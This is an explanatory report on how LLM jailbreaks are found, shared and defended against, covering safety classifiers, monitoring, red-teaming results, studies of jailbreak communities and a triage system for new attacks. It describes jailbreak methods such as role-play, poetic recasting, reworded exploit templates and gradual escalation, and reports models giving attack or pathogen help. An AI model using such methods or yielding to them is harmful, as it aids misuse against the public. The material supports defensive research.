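# The rapid spread of new LLM jailbreaks and the problem of keeping defences and training current

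## What a jailbreak is and why its spread matters

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and their developers want them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with ransomware or a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. The best-known early case is "Do Anything Now", a prompt that spread among ChatGPT users in 2023, who used it to get the model to play a character bound by none of its usual rules.

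Definitions differ on whether a jailbreak has to succeed. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, defines a jailbreak as any user input "intended to circumvent safety constraints", which includes failed attempts. Successful attempts matter most to the question of spread.

In spring 2026 investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. All four systems resisted to some extent, including through refusals and suspended accounts. The investigators got past this resistance on every system in under twelve hours of testing, as MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO published its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2026 without the prompts. GAO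 agreed with Anthropic that the investigators had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience when writing the plans.

Having to spend twelve hours finding a jailbreak is some barrier, at least to impatient people. Someone who copies a working jailbreak avoids that work, which is why spread deserves attention separately from discovery. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking techniques.

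### The layers around a deployed model

Developers stack several imperfect defences so that an attacker who gets through one still has to get through the rest. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic listed access controls, safety training, safety classifiers and offline monitoring. Access controls determine who may use which model, and the other layers deal with what people do once they have access.

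Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, developers show the model thousands of requests it should refuse, and it learns to recognise some other forbidden requests, but not all. One reason is that the model has also learned to follow instructions, and Kumari's *Explained* (2026) says that jailbreaks exploit the gap between these two aims. Another is that the model estimates from examples where the line between answering and refusing lies. Better examples improve that estimate, but *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that no model generalises perfectly, so some of the boundary stays open to attack.

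A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic trained its first generation on artificial examples based on written rules, which allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making restricted chemicals. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. The second generation uses less compute. A simple probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that checks both the request and the reply. Testers made 198,000 attempts against it over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

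Those are a developer's figures for its own product. The security company Gray Swan tests many developers' models, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, which they probably are not, fifty tries at 1.4% would give about an even chance of at least one success.

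Fifty tries also leave records, so monitoring adds another layer of defence. Developers search past conversations for patterns of misuse and ban the accounts behind them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* justifies this as a way to study jailbreaks and shut them down. The Times report credits monitoring with exposing Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Monitoring is limited by the volume of traffic and by companies' reluctance to bar legitimate users.

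All this applies only when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without a classifier or monitoring, and remove its safety training.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, and two neighbouring terms

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a third category, minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks out of caution. Anthropic says the finding that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a minor jailbreak.

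Researchers have not agreed on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. CNAS defines a universal jailbreak as one that uses the same added text to draw forbidden answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing non-profit FAR.AI, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain of misuse. A jailbreak that worked only in biology would meet FAR.AI's definition but might not meet a stricter one. A claim that a model has "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the speaker gives the threshold.

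The number of jailbreaks found also depends on who has looked and for how long. FAR.AI found numerous universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mention a universal jailbreak that did get cyberattack assistance out of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the count of zero reflects only what one search found.

Searches of this sort are called red teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failures. GAO notes that, for generative AI, the term has come close in meaning to penetration testing, in which a company has people attack its own defences. Red teamers and criminals may use the same jailbreak, but red teamers have permission and report the result to the developer.

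Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two, and the Times report lists a form of it among jailbreaking methods. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides invisible text in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter is the victim of this attack, whereas a person who jailbreaks a model wants the forbidden output.

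### Exploit and payload

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of jailbreaks that circulated during 2023, divides a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets the model past its safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request. The paper writes the whole prompt as *e* | *p*, and in a universal jailbreak the exploit *e* can stay fixed while the payload *p* changes with every user. "Do Anything Now" was an exploit to which people added whatever question they had.

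The separation makes exploits easy to share. An exploit need not contain a harmful question, so its author can post it without knowing or caring what others will ask, and the people who copy it need no skill. JailbreakChat, a public website of the time, collected universal jailbreaks as templates with a slot for the request, and logged-in users voted the ones that worked to the top. A jailbreak built around a single payload can't be reused for other requests. Piet and colleagues reason that it therefore takes more effort to use and is rarer, and they believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild have been universal. This belief is not based on a count, and their dataset leaves out single-payload jailbreaks.

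A jailbreak can keep working after the model it was written for has been replaced. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a publicly available jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. Jailbreaks can also use images or audio instead of text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) surveys work in which researchers tuned such inputs until a single one could get a model to comply with many different requests it would otherwise refuse.

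Sometimes the two parts are hard to separate. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by recasting harmful requests as poetry. An attacker using this method has to rewrite the payload each time, so people share the method, and two poems that use it may have hardly a word in common. Jailbreaks that rely on the same weakness make up an attack family, however differently they are worded. Defenders usually do better to count families than individual prompts, because a single response may cover a thousand rewordings of one trick, while one prompt from an unfamiliar family may require a new response.

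### Who publishes jailbreaks, and why

Academics publish jailbreaks because publishing is their job, and because other researchers cannot test a defence against attacks they have never seen. Piet and colleagues released their dataset, arguing that its jailbreaks were already public and that the benefit to defenders therefore outweighed the added risk. Security firms do similar work, with a commercial interest in showing that the problem is real. The firm LayerX told Anthropic in spring 2026 about a way past Claude's guardrails, and it still worked weeks later when the Times described it. Anthropic may have chosen to leave it open, since closing it might also have hindered customers who test their own networks.

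Hobbyists post jailbreaks for an audience. One who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Outsiders have difficulty settling such disputes because a screenshot can show that a model said something alarming without showing that any safeguard failed.

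Others publish jailbreaks out of frustration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that when private reporting breaks down, people go public to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix. They partly blame the non-disclosure agreements attached to developers' reward programmes, which leave anyone who finds a jailbreak to choose between staying silent indefinitely and posting it on X.

Some people who find jailbreaks keep them secret so that the developer will not block them before they have been used. Any measurement of spread therefore covers only the jailbreaks that somebody chose to share or that a developer caught in use.

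### Why a fix differs from a software patch

An ordinary software flaw can usually be traced to a specific place in the code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. A programmer can fix this by replacing the faulty query with a parameterised one, which sends the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the input as an instruction.

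David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token, a small piece of text. He is writing about prompt injection, but his warning about filters that look for known bad phrases also applies to jailbreaks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request. Blocking one wording does not fix the underlying weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and GAO cites findings by the US standards institute NIST and others that nobody can fully secure any AI system.

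Attacks on ordinary software can also continue after a fix is known. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, because a fix protects only the websites whose owners apply it. A developer that runs its own model has one advantage here, because a change on its servers reaches every user at once.

The developer can update the classifier quickly. Retraining a frontier model is expensive and slow, and Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training in deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. The model also writes code, translates and answers medical questions, so the developer has to check that retraining hasn't made it worse at any of these. A classifier is smaller and does only one task. The developer can train it on fresh examples and replace it without changing the main model. Piet and colleagues retrained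 theirs every week.

Anthropic did this with Fable 5. It had an improved classifier ready within about two weeks, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the new classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. Google has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They may be talking about different kinds of fix, since a classifier can be trained to block a known family of jailbreaks in days or weeks while the underlying model remains as vulnerable as before.

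### Four intervals

Whether a jailbreak spreads "fast" depends on what it is racing against. Four intervals need comparing:

1. **Discovery to wide circulation.** The clock starts when someone first gets the jailbreak to work and stops when people with no link to the finder are using it.
2. **Circulation to a fix.** This ends when the developer's safeguards reliably block the jailbreak.
3. **Circulation to a revised test or standard.** This ends when the test suites and standards that buyers and auditors rely on cover the attack family.
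4. **Circulation to revised teaching.** This ends when courses and exercises for security staff cover it.

None of these times is easy to measure. The date of discovery is hidden when finders keep a jailbreak secret, and circulation is gradual, so its date depends on how many users the observer counts as "wide". The time to a fix can even be negative. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports privately, allows a set time for a repair and only then publishes, so that the fix can be in place before circulation begins. At the other extreme, the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had remained unfixed across a change of model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model, which would replace such anecdotes with a record.

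A late fix leaves users exposed for as long as the jailbreak works. The harm from a late test is harder to see, because a model can pass it and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that has been public for months. If staff are taught late, they do not recognise jailbreaks in their own logs. In December 2025, three years after the term "prompt injection" was coined, David C noted that many, but not all, courses for developers of AI systems covered it.

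## How fast jailbreaks spread, and how much of what spreads is new

Researchers can time the spread of a jailbreak only if the people who share it leave dated posts, as many did in ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from fourteen sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The revised paper covers December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mostly on labels from the platforms' users. Three people then relabelled a random 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. A user's label shows only that someone offered the prompt as a jailbreak, and commenters often debated whether it worked.

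People edit jailbreaks as they copy them, so the researchers grouped similar prompts to identify altered versions. They compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5, then used an algorithm to find densely linked groups. This gave 131 groups. About 91% held fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small groups came from two accounts, appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

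Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on jailbreaks that work, and that a jailbreak soon vanishes if nobody passes it on. That is plausible, but a group of jailbreaks only becomes large because people copy them, so its size and its reach partly measure the same thing.

The group of jailbreak prompts built around "Do Anything Now" first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later. Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after the first post on Reddit or Discord. A group that the researchers named "Anarchy" spread more slowly. It started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts in public, where someone might detect them, and think the delay may have been intentional. This single case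 can't show how long secrecy usually delays the spread of jailbreaks.

These timings cover only the period from the first post the researchers could see to the first copy on another platform. At that point, perhaps only a handful of people on the second platform had seen the prompt. To choose Discord servers, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the twenty servers with the most members and kept those with channels for collecting prompts. The study therefore missed groups that weren't listed in the directory. If those groups were as secretive as the people sharing the Anarchy prompts, jailbreaks as a whole took longer to reach websites than the 23-day average suggests.

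Jailbreaks used to reach the websites three weeks late, but before the data ended, new ones were starting there. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts, and two of the eleven main groups appeared only on FlowGPT, one of the three websites.

Nearly 90% of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT listed GPT-3.5 as their target, but prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on other models too. The most effective prompt against Google's PaLM 2 got answers to 91% of forbidden questions, and the most effective against the Chinese model ChatGLM got answers to 97%. Five prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

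Attackers may also pick up jailbreaks from academic papers and the code released with them. Shen and colleagues did not track that route, so their figure of 23 days does not cover it. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, wrote that how jailbreaks originate and evolve in practice was still "largely unexplored", and their own data do not trace it either. Neither study reports how long a jailbreak takes to get from a preprint to a working copy in a code repository, and from there to an attack.

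### Sharing groups and hoarding

Large groups still share jailbreaks. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, reported in May 2026 that David McCarthy runs a group of nearly 9,000 people who exchange and discuss techniques, and that he spends most of his time trying to break Gemini, Llama, Grok and ChatGPT. The article draws on the Guardian's interview with another jailbreaker, Valen Tagliabue. According to AInauten's *Meet the AI jailbreakers*, a digest of the Guardian's 29 April article, Tagliabue got ChatGPT and Claude to explain how to sequence lethal pathogens and bypass drug resistance.

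Other groups are bigger. A Discord server co-founded by John V, an associate of Pliny the Liberator, has 40,000 members, according to the podcast Latent Space. Criminals gather in some of the same places. The threat-intelligence firm Open Measures found jailbreakers and other attackers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*.

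A group's size is a poor guide to how many of its members invent jailbreaks. In the 2023 data, 803 accounts posted at least one jailbreak, and 79% of those posted exactly one. Only 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The most prolific account posted 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. If today's groups resemble those of 2023, a server with tens of thousands of members may depend on a few people to write jailbreaks that the rest copy.

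Jailbreakers disagree about whether to publish. Pliny and John V belong to BT6, a collective of 28 hackers that favours open release, and Pliny has published many of his prompt templates. Latent Space claims that one of his text patterns is now so deeply embedded in model weights that it appears in WhatsApp messages without being asked for. If that is right, published jailbreaks reach models through training data as well as through users.

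Other people work for the developers. Tagliabue spent much of 2025 testing Claude with Anthropic. He had earlier won HackAPrompt, a contest partly funded by large AI companies that drew 30,000 entrants within a year. A third option is to hoard jailbreaks, which the Times report in The Indian Express mentions without estimating how common it is.

Published timings probably overstate how fast the average jailbreak spreads, because some people keep their jailbreaks private and many of those that surface do so because somebody wanted them to spread. A private jailbreak reaches fewer people but may work for longer, since the developer has no example of it to train a classifier on.

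### How long experts need to find one

Different people can find the same jailbreak independently, so the time an expert needs to find one limits how much protection secrecy can give. Some of the most useful recent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation.

In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with the model, AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked in agentic settings, where the model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version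 OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

OpenAI also hired outside red teamers, and says its launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that they found and it could verify. That is good evidence about attacks OpenAI already knew of, but much weaker evidence about attacks that another six hours of expert work would have found.

AISI also jailbroke Claude Fable 5. CNAS reports, from Anthropic's model card, that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. CNAS does not say whether this jailbreak was universal, so the time is not strictly comparable with the six hours for GPT-5.5. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Both accounts can be right, because a specialist team may need less than a week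 to do something that nearly everyone else who tries fails to do.

The same thing seems to have happened with GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and dealt with them, but AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one of its reference chips for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, but this still left weaknesses for AISI's experts to find.

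The 2026 results are hard to read as a trend because the tests covered different models, kinds of harm and testers. In January a long search found no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's newest classifiers. In February AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and CNAS says the technique made them easier to find again. The order of events fits that account, but OpenAI did not name a technique when it described the GPT-5.5 test. Since then Anthropic has reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, released in September, though a less severe one might still take only hours to find.

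According to the Times report, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models in 2025. Their misinformation prompts succeeded every time against Meta's and DeepSeek's models and more than 80% of the time against Google's and OpenAI's.

These figures weaken the case for relying on secrecy as a defence. If one team can find a universal jailbreak in a working day, a second team may independently find the same one or something similar. AISI tells the developer what it has found, so the developer can respond before release, but a criminal group with similar skills would have no reason to tell the developer.

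### Whether new papers describe new weaknesses

New jailbreaks can appear every week without anyone discovering a new weakness. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a major machine-learning conference, makes this complaint about academic research. It compares the field to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for small gains in accuracy. In the essay's caricature, a paper modifies a method that already works on some models and announces a 5% higher success rate.

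The author criticizes role-play jailbreaks the most. Researchers already know that a fictional scenario can get a model to answer, so another scenario teaches them nothing about why safeguards fail. The author makes the same objection to new encodings of a request. The author also criticizes papers that alter an attack slightly to get past a patch, because nobody should have expected the patch to remove the underlying weakness. Researchers' habits support the complaint. To measure a model's robustness, they still use GCG, an automated attack from 2023, and ignore most of its marginally better successors.

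On this view, a break in a defence that its makers claim is robust would count as new, as would a kind of weakness that nobody has described. The author also welcomes work on systems that differ from earlier ones, such as models that take images or act as agents.

The essay includes several objections from colleagues. One is that people are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers would have to apply the standard too. Another is that incremental papers bring researchers into the field, and the knowledge they build may lead to a breakthrough. The author largely accepts this but would rather these researchers started on more promising problems.

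Another objection is that deployed systems are becoming harder to break. The author agrees, but attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to tell what has improved. The author still considers worst-case robustness unsolved and notes that every system has been broken in some way. AISI's 2026 results are consistent with this.

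The essay contains no count of papers, so its claim about "most" of them is one researcher's impression. It also applies an academic's standard of novelty, which is not always the defender's. Shen and colleagues tested this difference, in effect, after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023. About 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tried then succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The researchers reworded the most effective ones and measured again:

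| Share of words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 47.7% |
| 1% | 51.7% |
| 5% | 77.8% |
| 10% | 85.7% |

An academic would count a prompt with a tenth of its words changed as the same jailbreak, but it is a new problem for anyone whose filter caught the original and misses the copy. The person who sends the copy may never have read a research paper.

Even the count of 131 groups in the 2023 data overstates the number of distinct weaknesses, because the groups are based on Levenshtein distance, which compares spelling. Two prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words can fall into different groups. Several of the eleven main groups were variations on role-play or fiction, so there are fewer attack families than groups, though the data doesn't show how many. New weaknesses therefore seem to appear a good deal more slowly than new wordings.

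### Two million conversations

Creo and colleagues looked for novelty in what people type to chatbots, using 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Nearly two million came from LMSYS and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. The other four datasets included ShareGPT, where people posted unusual exchanges with ChatGPT, and records from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

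The researchers classified the conversations by toxicity, a score from 0 to 1 that a program gives a text for how abusive or offensive it is. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the model's side did too. This gave 73,941 failed attempts and 36,288 successful ones, together about 5% of all conversations. To keep the large datasets from dominating the analysis, they took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, for a total of 103,981.

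They then measured the complexity of the text in twelve ways, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary, how far a program could compress it, how hard it was to read and how well a small language model could predict it. With samples this large almost any difference is statistically significant, so they reported the size of each difference as Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X and Y are values drawn at random from the two groups being compared. Zero means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means one group always does. The researchers treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

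Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences, and the mean effect size was 0.016. The largest difference, 0.20, was in length. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen successful jailbreak would be longer than a randomly chosen normal conversation about 60% of the time. Successful jailbreaks also had a slightly less varied vocabulary (−0.18). Shen and colleagues had earlier mapped prompts by meaning and found a similar resemblance, with most jailbreaks lying close to harmless prompts for role-playing games.

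The researchers could track changes over time only in WildChat, since the other datasets had no dates or covered short periods. The complexity of users' messages hardly changed from month to month (−0.025 on average). The toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023 (−0.217) and mostly stayed down, which the researchers attribute to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity while defences improve, and they dispute the common view that jailbreaking is an endlessly escalating arms race.

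The conclusion depends heavily on using toxicity as a proxy for jailbreaking. A polite request for help with a nerve agent might score low and count as normal, while an insult that the model repeated back could count as a successful jailbreak. Many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look harmless. The method is likely to classify these subtler ones as normal, which would make jailbreaks as a whole look simpler than they are.

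Textual complexity is also a doubtful measure of skill. An attacker may work for a week on a prompt that ends up as two plain sentences, and compression ratios and readability scores would not reflect that work.

Shen and colleagues found more change over time in jailbreaks that people had chosen to post. These prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of regular prompts, and grew over the year. They were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. It looks as if their writers were adapting to defences. The two studies need not conflict, because the people who write posted jailbreaks are a small, persistent group, whereas most WildChat users are using the chatbot for other things.

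### Skilled attackers in the data

Creo and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only what users attempted during the study period, and that researchers or other advanced actors might develop stronger jailbreaks that laypeople could then copy. Their specialist datasets only partly address this possibility. They read a sample of the DEF CON and ShareGPT conversations, and in most of them people were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the system, probably to prepare for a later jailbreak attempt.

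The largest differences in the study are between the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON participants, who differed by 0.45 in conversation length and 0.39 in compressibility, far more than jailbreakers differed from ordinary users. Creo and colleagues take this as a sign that specialists and the public are much alike, since the widest gap lies within one population. But DEF CON participants are the most specialised group in the data, so the gap could equally reflect a change in how such specialists work or differences between the two events. Two years of data are too few to tell which explanation is right.

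Ordinary conversations are decent evidence about ordinary users, at least in the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but poor evidence about people who keep their jailbreaks private, avoid public chatbots or test models under contract. Nobody would have learned from WildChat, for example, that a specialist team could break GPT-5.5 in six hours. Among developers and expert testers, though, the contest does look like an arms race, with large automated searches on one side and new attack techniques on the other.

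Jailbreaks that experts find can still reach ordinary users quickly if someone shares them. A stable level of complexity in users' jailbreaks is therefore weak reassurance about the future, because it reflects only what they have been able to find or copy so far and could change with one well-publicised prompt.

Creo and colleagues conclude that academics like themselves may be the only source of truly novel and highly complex jailbreaks, and warn that publishing one could upset the present balance before defenders adapt. "Only" seems too strong, given what government testers and private groups can do. The warning is also hard to reconcile with *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, which argues that most academic jailbreaks are hardly novel. If both are roughly right, the risk is concentrated in the few papers that expose a new weakness, which are also the ones defenders can learn most from.

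## Watching for new jailbreaks and deciding which are urgent

A team that watches for new jailbreaks sees far more posts than weaknesses. Most posts reword something the team has already dealt with, some describe jailbreaks that don't work, and a few need a response the same day. Sorting them takes six steps:

1. Choose which sources to watch.
2. Filter out the posts that have nothing to do with jailbreaks.
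3. Match each remaining report to an attack family.
4. Confirm the jailbreak on the team's own system, with permission.
5. Rate how serious it is.
6. Assign it to a named person with a deadline.

The later steps cost more. A program can reject a post for a fraction of a cent, while a tester may need an afternoon to confirm one jailbreak. The early steps therefore have to remove most of the material without discarding the jailbreaks that matter.

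In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) describe a system that automates much of this work. They used it to collect 198 distinct attack prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, then tested the prompts on nine commercial models. Those models are old now, but the paper follows the prompts from forum post to risk score, so a team can learn where each step goes wrong.

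### Choosing sources and filtering them

PrompTrend has a separate collecting program, or agent, for each kind of platform. Every hour the agents check three Reddit forums, code repositories on GitHub, public Discord servers, X and specialist security forums. On Reddit they favour threads with many comments per upvote, because the researchers take lively discussion as a sign that someone has found something.

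The agents first score each post against a list of 127 security terms and drop any that score below 0.7. A language model then rates each remaining post on its relevance and how much harm the technique could do. When one agent finds a new term, the system adds it to the shared list.

Running the keyword check first saves money because it costs less than the language model. But jailbreaks from unfamiliar families are the most likely to lack familiar vocabulary, so the keyword check may drop them before the language model can score them. A team can estimate how many jailbreaks it misses by having someone read a small random sample of the rejected posts every week. The language model processes posts by people who manipulate such models, and any post could contain a prompt injection, so the model should be able to score posts and do nothing else.

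The paper's figures for volume don't match. Gasmi and colleagues write that filtering cuts about 2.1 million daily posts to 43,000 candidates and then to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, yet their dataset began with 352 candidates from five months. Perhaps the larger figures describe what the system could process. The researchers could parse 312 of the 352, and removing near-duplicates left 198. Of these, 85 came from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub, 15 from the security forums and none from X, although an agent was monitoring it.

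A team without such a system can start with sources that other people have already partly filtered. Public databases of attack papers save a lot of reading, but security vendors run some of them and have a commercial reason to make the threat look large. Public trackers can have a similar conflict of interest. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also carries out private evaluations for AI labs.

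Official advisories also report new jailbreaks. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, published one about two jailbreaks, the first of which affected chatbots from eight vendors. It rated both as "of low severity on their own", so a jailbreak that works on many vendors' chatbots isn't necessarily urgent.

### Matching a report to a family and confirming it

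PrompTrend removes duplicate prompts by comparing their meaning. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents what the prompt is about, then treats two prompts as duplicates if their lists are similar enough (a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85, where 1 is identical). This should catch many rewordings that a comparison of spelling would miss. Two prompts can exploit the same weakness while asking about quite different things, so someone who knows the attack families still has to sort the prompts into them.

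A published taxonomy makes new jailbreaks easier to classify. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques for its leaderboard and broke them down into building blocks that a program could recombine. A team can describe a newly posted jailbreak as a set of known blocks plus anything those blocks don't cover. If they cover all of it, the jailbreak probably belongs to a known family.

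A new jailbreak can be dangerous even if it belongs to a known family. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI combined public techniques at random, without human steering, and found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Matching a new jailbreak to a known family therefore helps the team decide which defence to check first, but they can only find out whether that defence holds by testing it.

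Before testing, the system's owner should agree in writing what the testers may ask for and which accounts they may use. The provider may suspend an account because a tester's traffic looks the same as an attacker's.

MLCommons (2026) recommends running each harmful request both with and without the attack. If the model answers the plain request, the jailbreak is not what caused the failure. MLCommons also starts every test in a fresh conversation so that earlier exchanges cannot affect the result. That suits a benchmark, but a security team also needs longer tests, because some jailbreaks escalate gradually. Kumari cites Microsoft's finding that one such technique could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

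It is often hard to decide whether a test succeeded. In the PrompTrend tests, 44.9% of replies were neither a clear refusal nor full compliance. Unless the team agrees beforehand how to count such replies, two testers can report different results for the same jailbreak. Many teams will use a program to judge the replies, and MLCommons warns that a program with a good overall score can still be regularly wrong on some attack families.

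Testing a jailbreak on another developer's model is a poor substitute for testing it on one's own. Gasmi and colleagues rewrote prompts in 71 ways, including translation, encoding and role-play, and only 12 of these methods (16.9%) had meaningful success against more than one family of models. The attacks succeeded in 4.1% of tests on Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.6% of tests on GPT-4.5. Jailbreaks from 2023, however, had often worked on several developers' models, so a team can't safely assume either that a jailbreak will transfer or that it won't.

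### What PrompTrend's scores are worth

The full PrompTrend score has six parts. Harm potential and the sophistication of the exploit each count for a fifth, and the rest comes equally from community adoption, effectiveness across models, persistence after patches and speed of spread. The study used only the first three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.33 × harm potential + 0.33 × sophistication + 0.33 × community adoption

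A jailbreak that anyone can copy is arguably more urgent than one that only an expert can use, so it is odd to count sophistication as a risk. Easier jailbreaks get higher ratings on the severity scales that appeared in 2026.

Scores up to 33 count as low risk, 34 to 66 as moderate, and higher scores as high. Moderate-risk prompts succeeded in 16.9% of tests and low-risk prompts in 11.3%. Success rose with the score, but the correlation was weak (0.318), and low-risk prompts worked too often to ignore.

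Both rates are far above the 2.0% that the paper reports across all its tests. The analysis of scores covers 22,152 tests, exactly a ninth of the 199,368 the researchers ran, so they may have counted a prompt as a success if it worked on any of the nine models. If so, the scores predict whether a prompt will work on at least one of the models, which is less useful to a team that runs only one.

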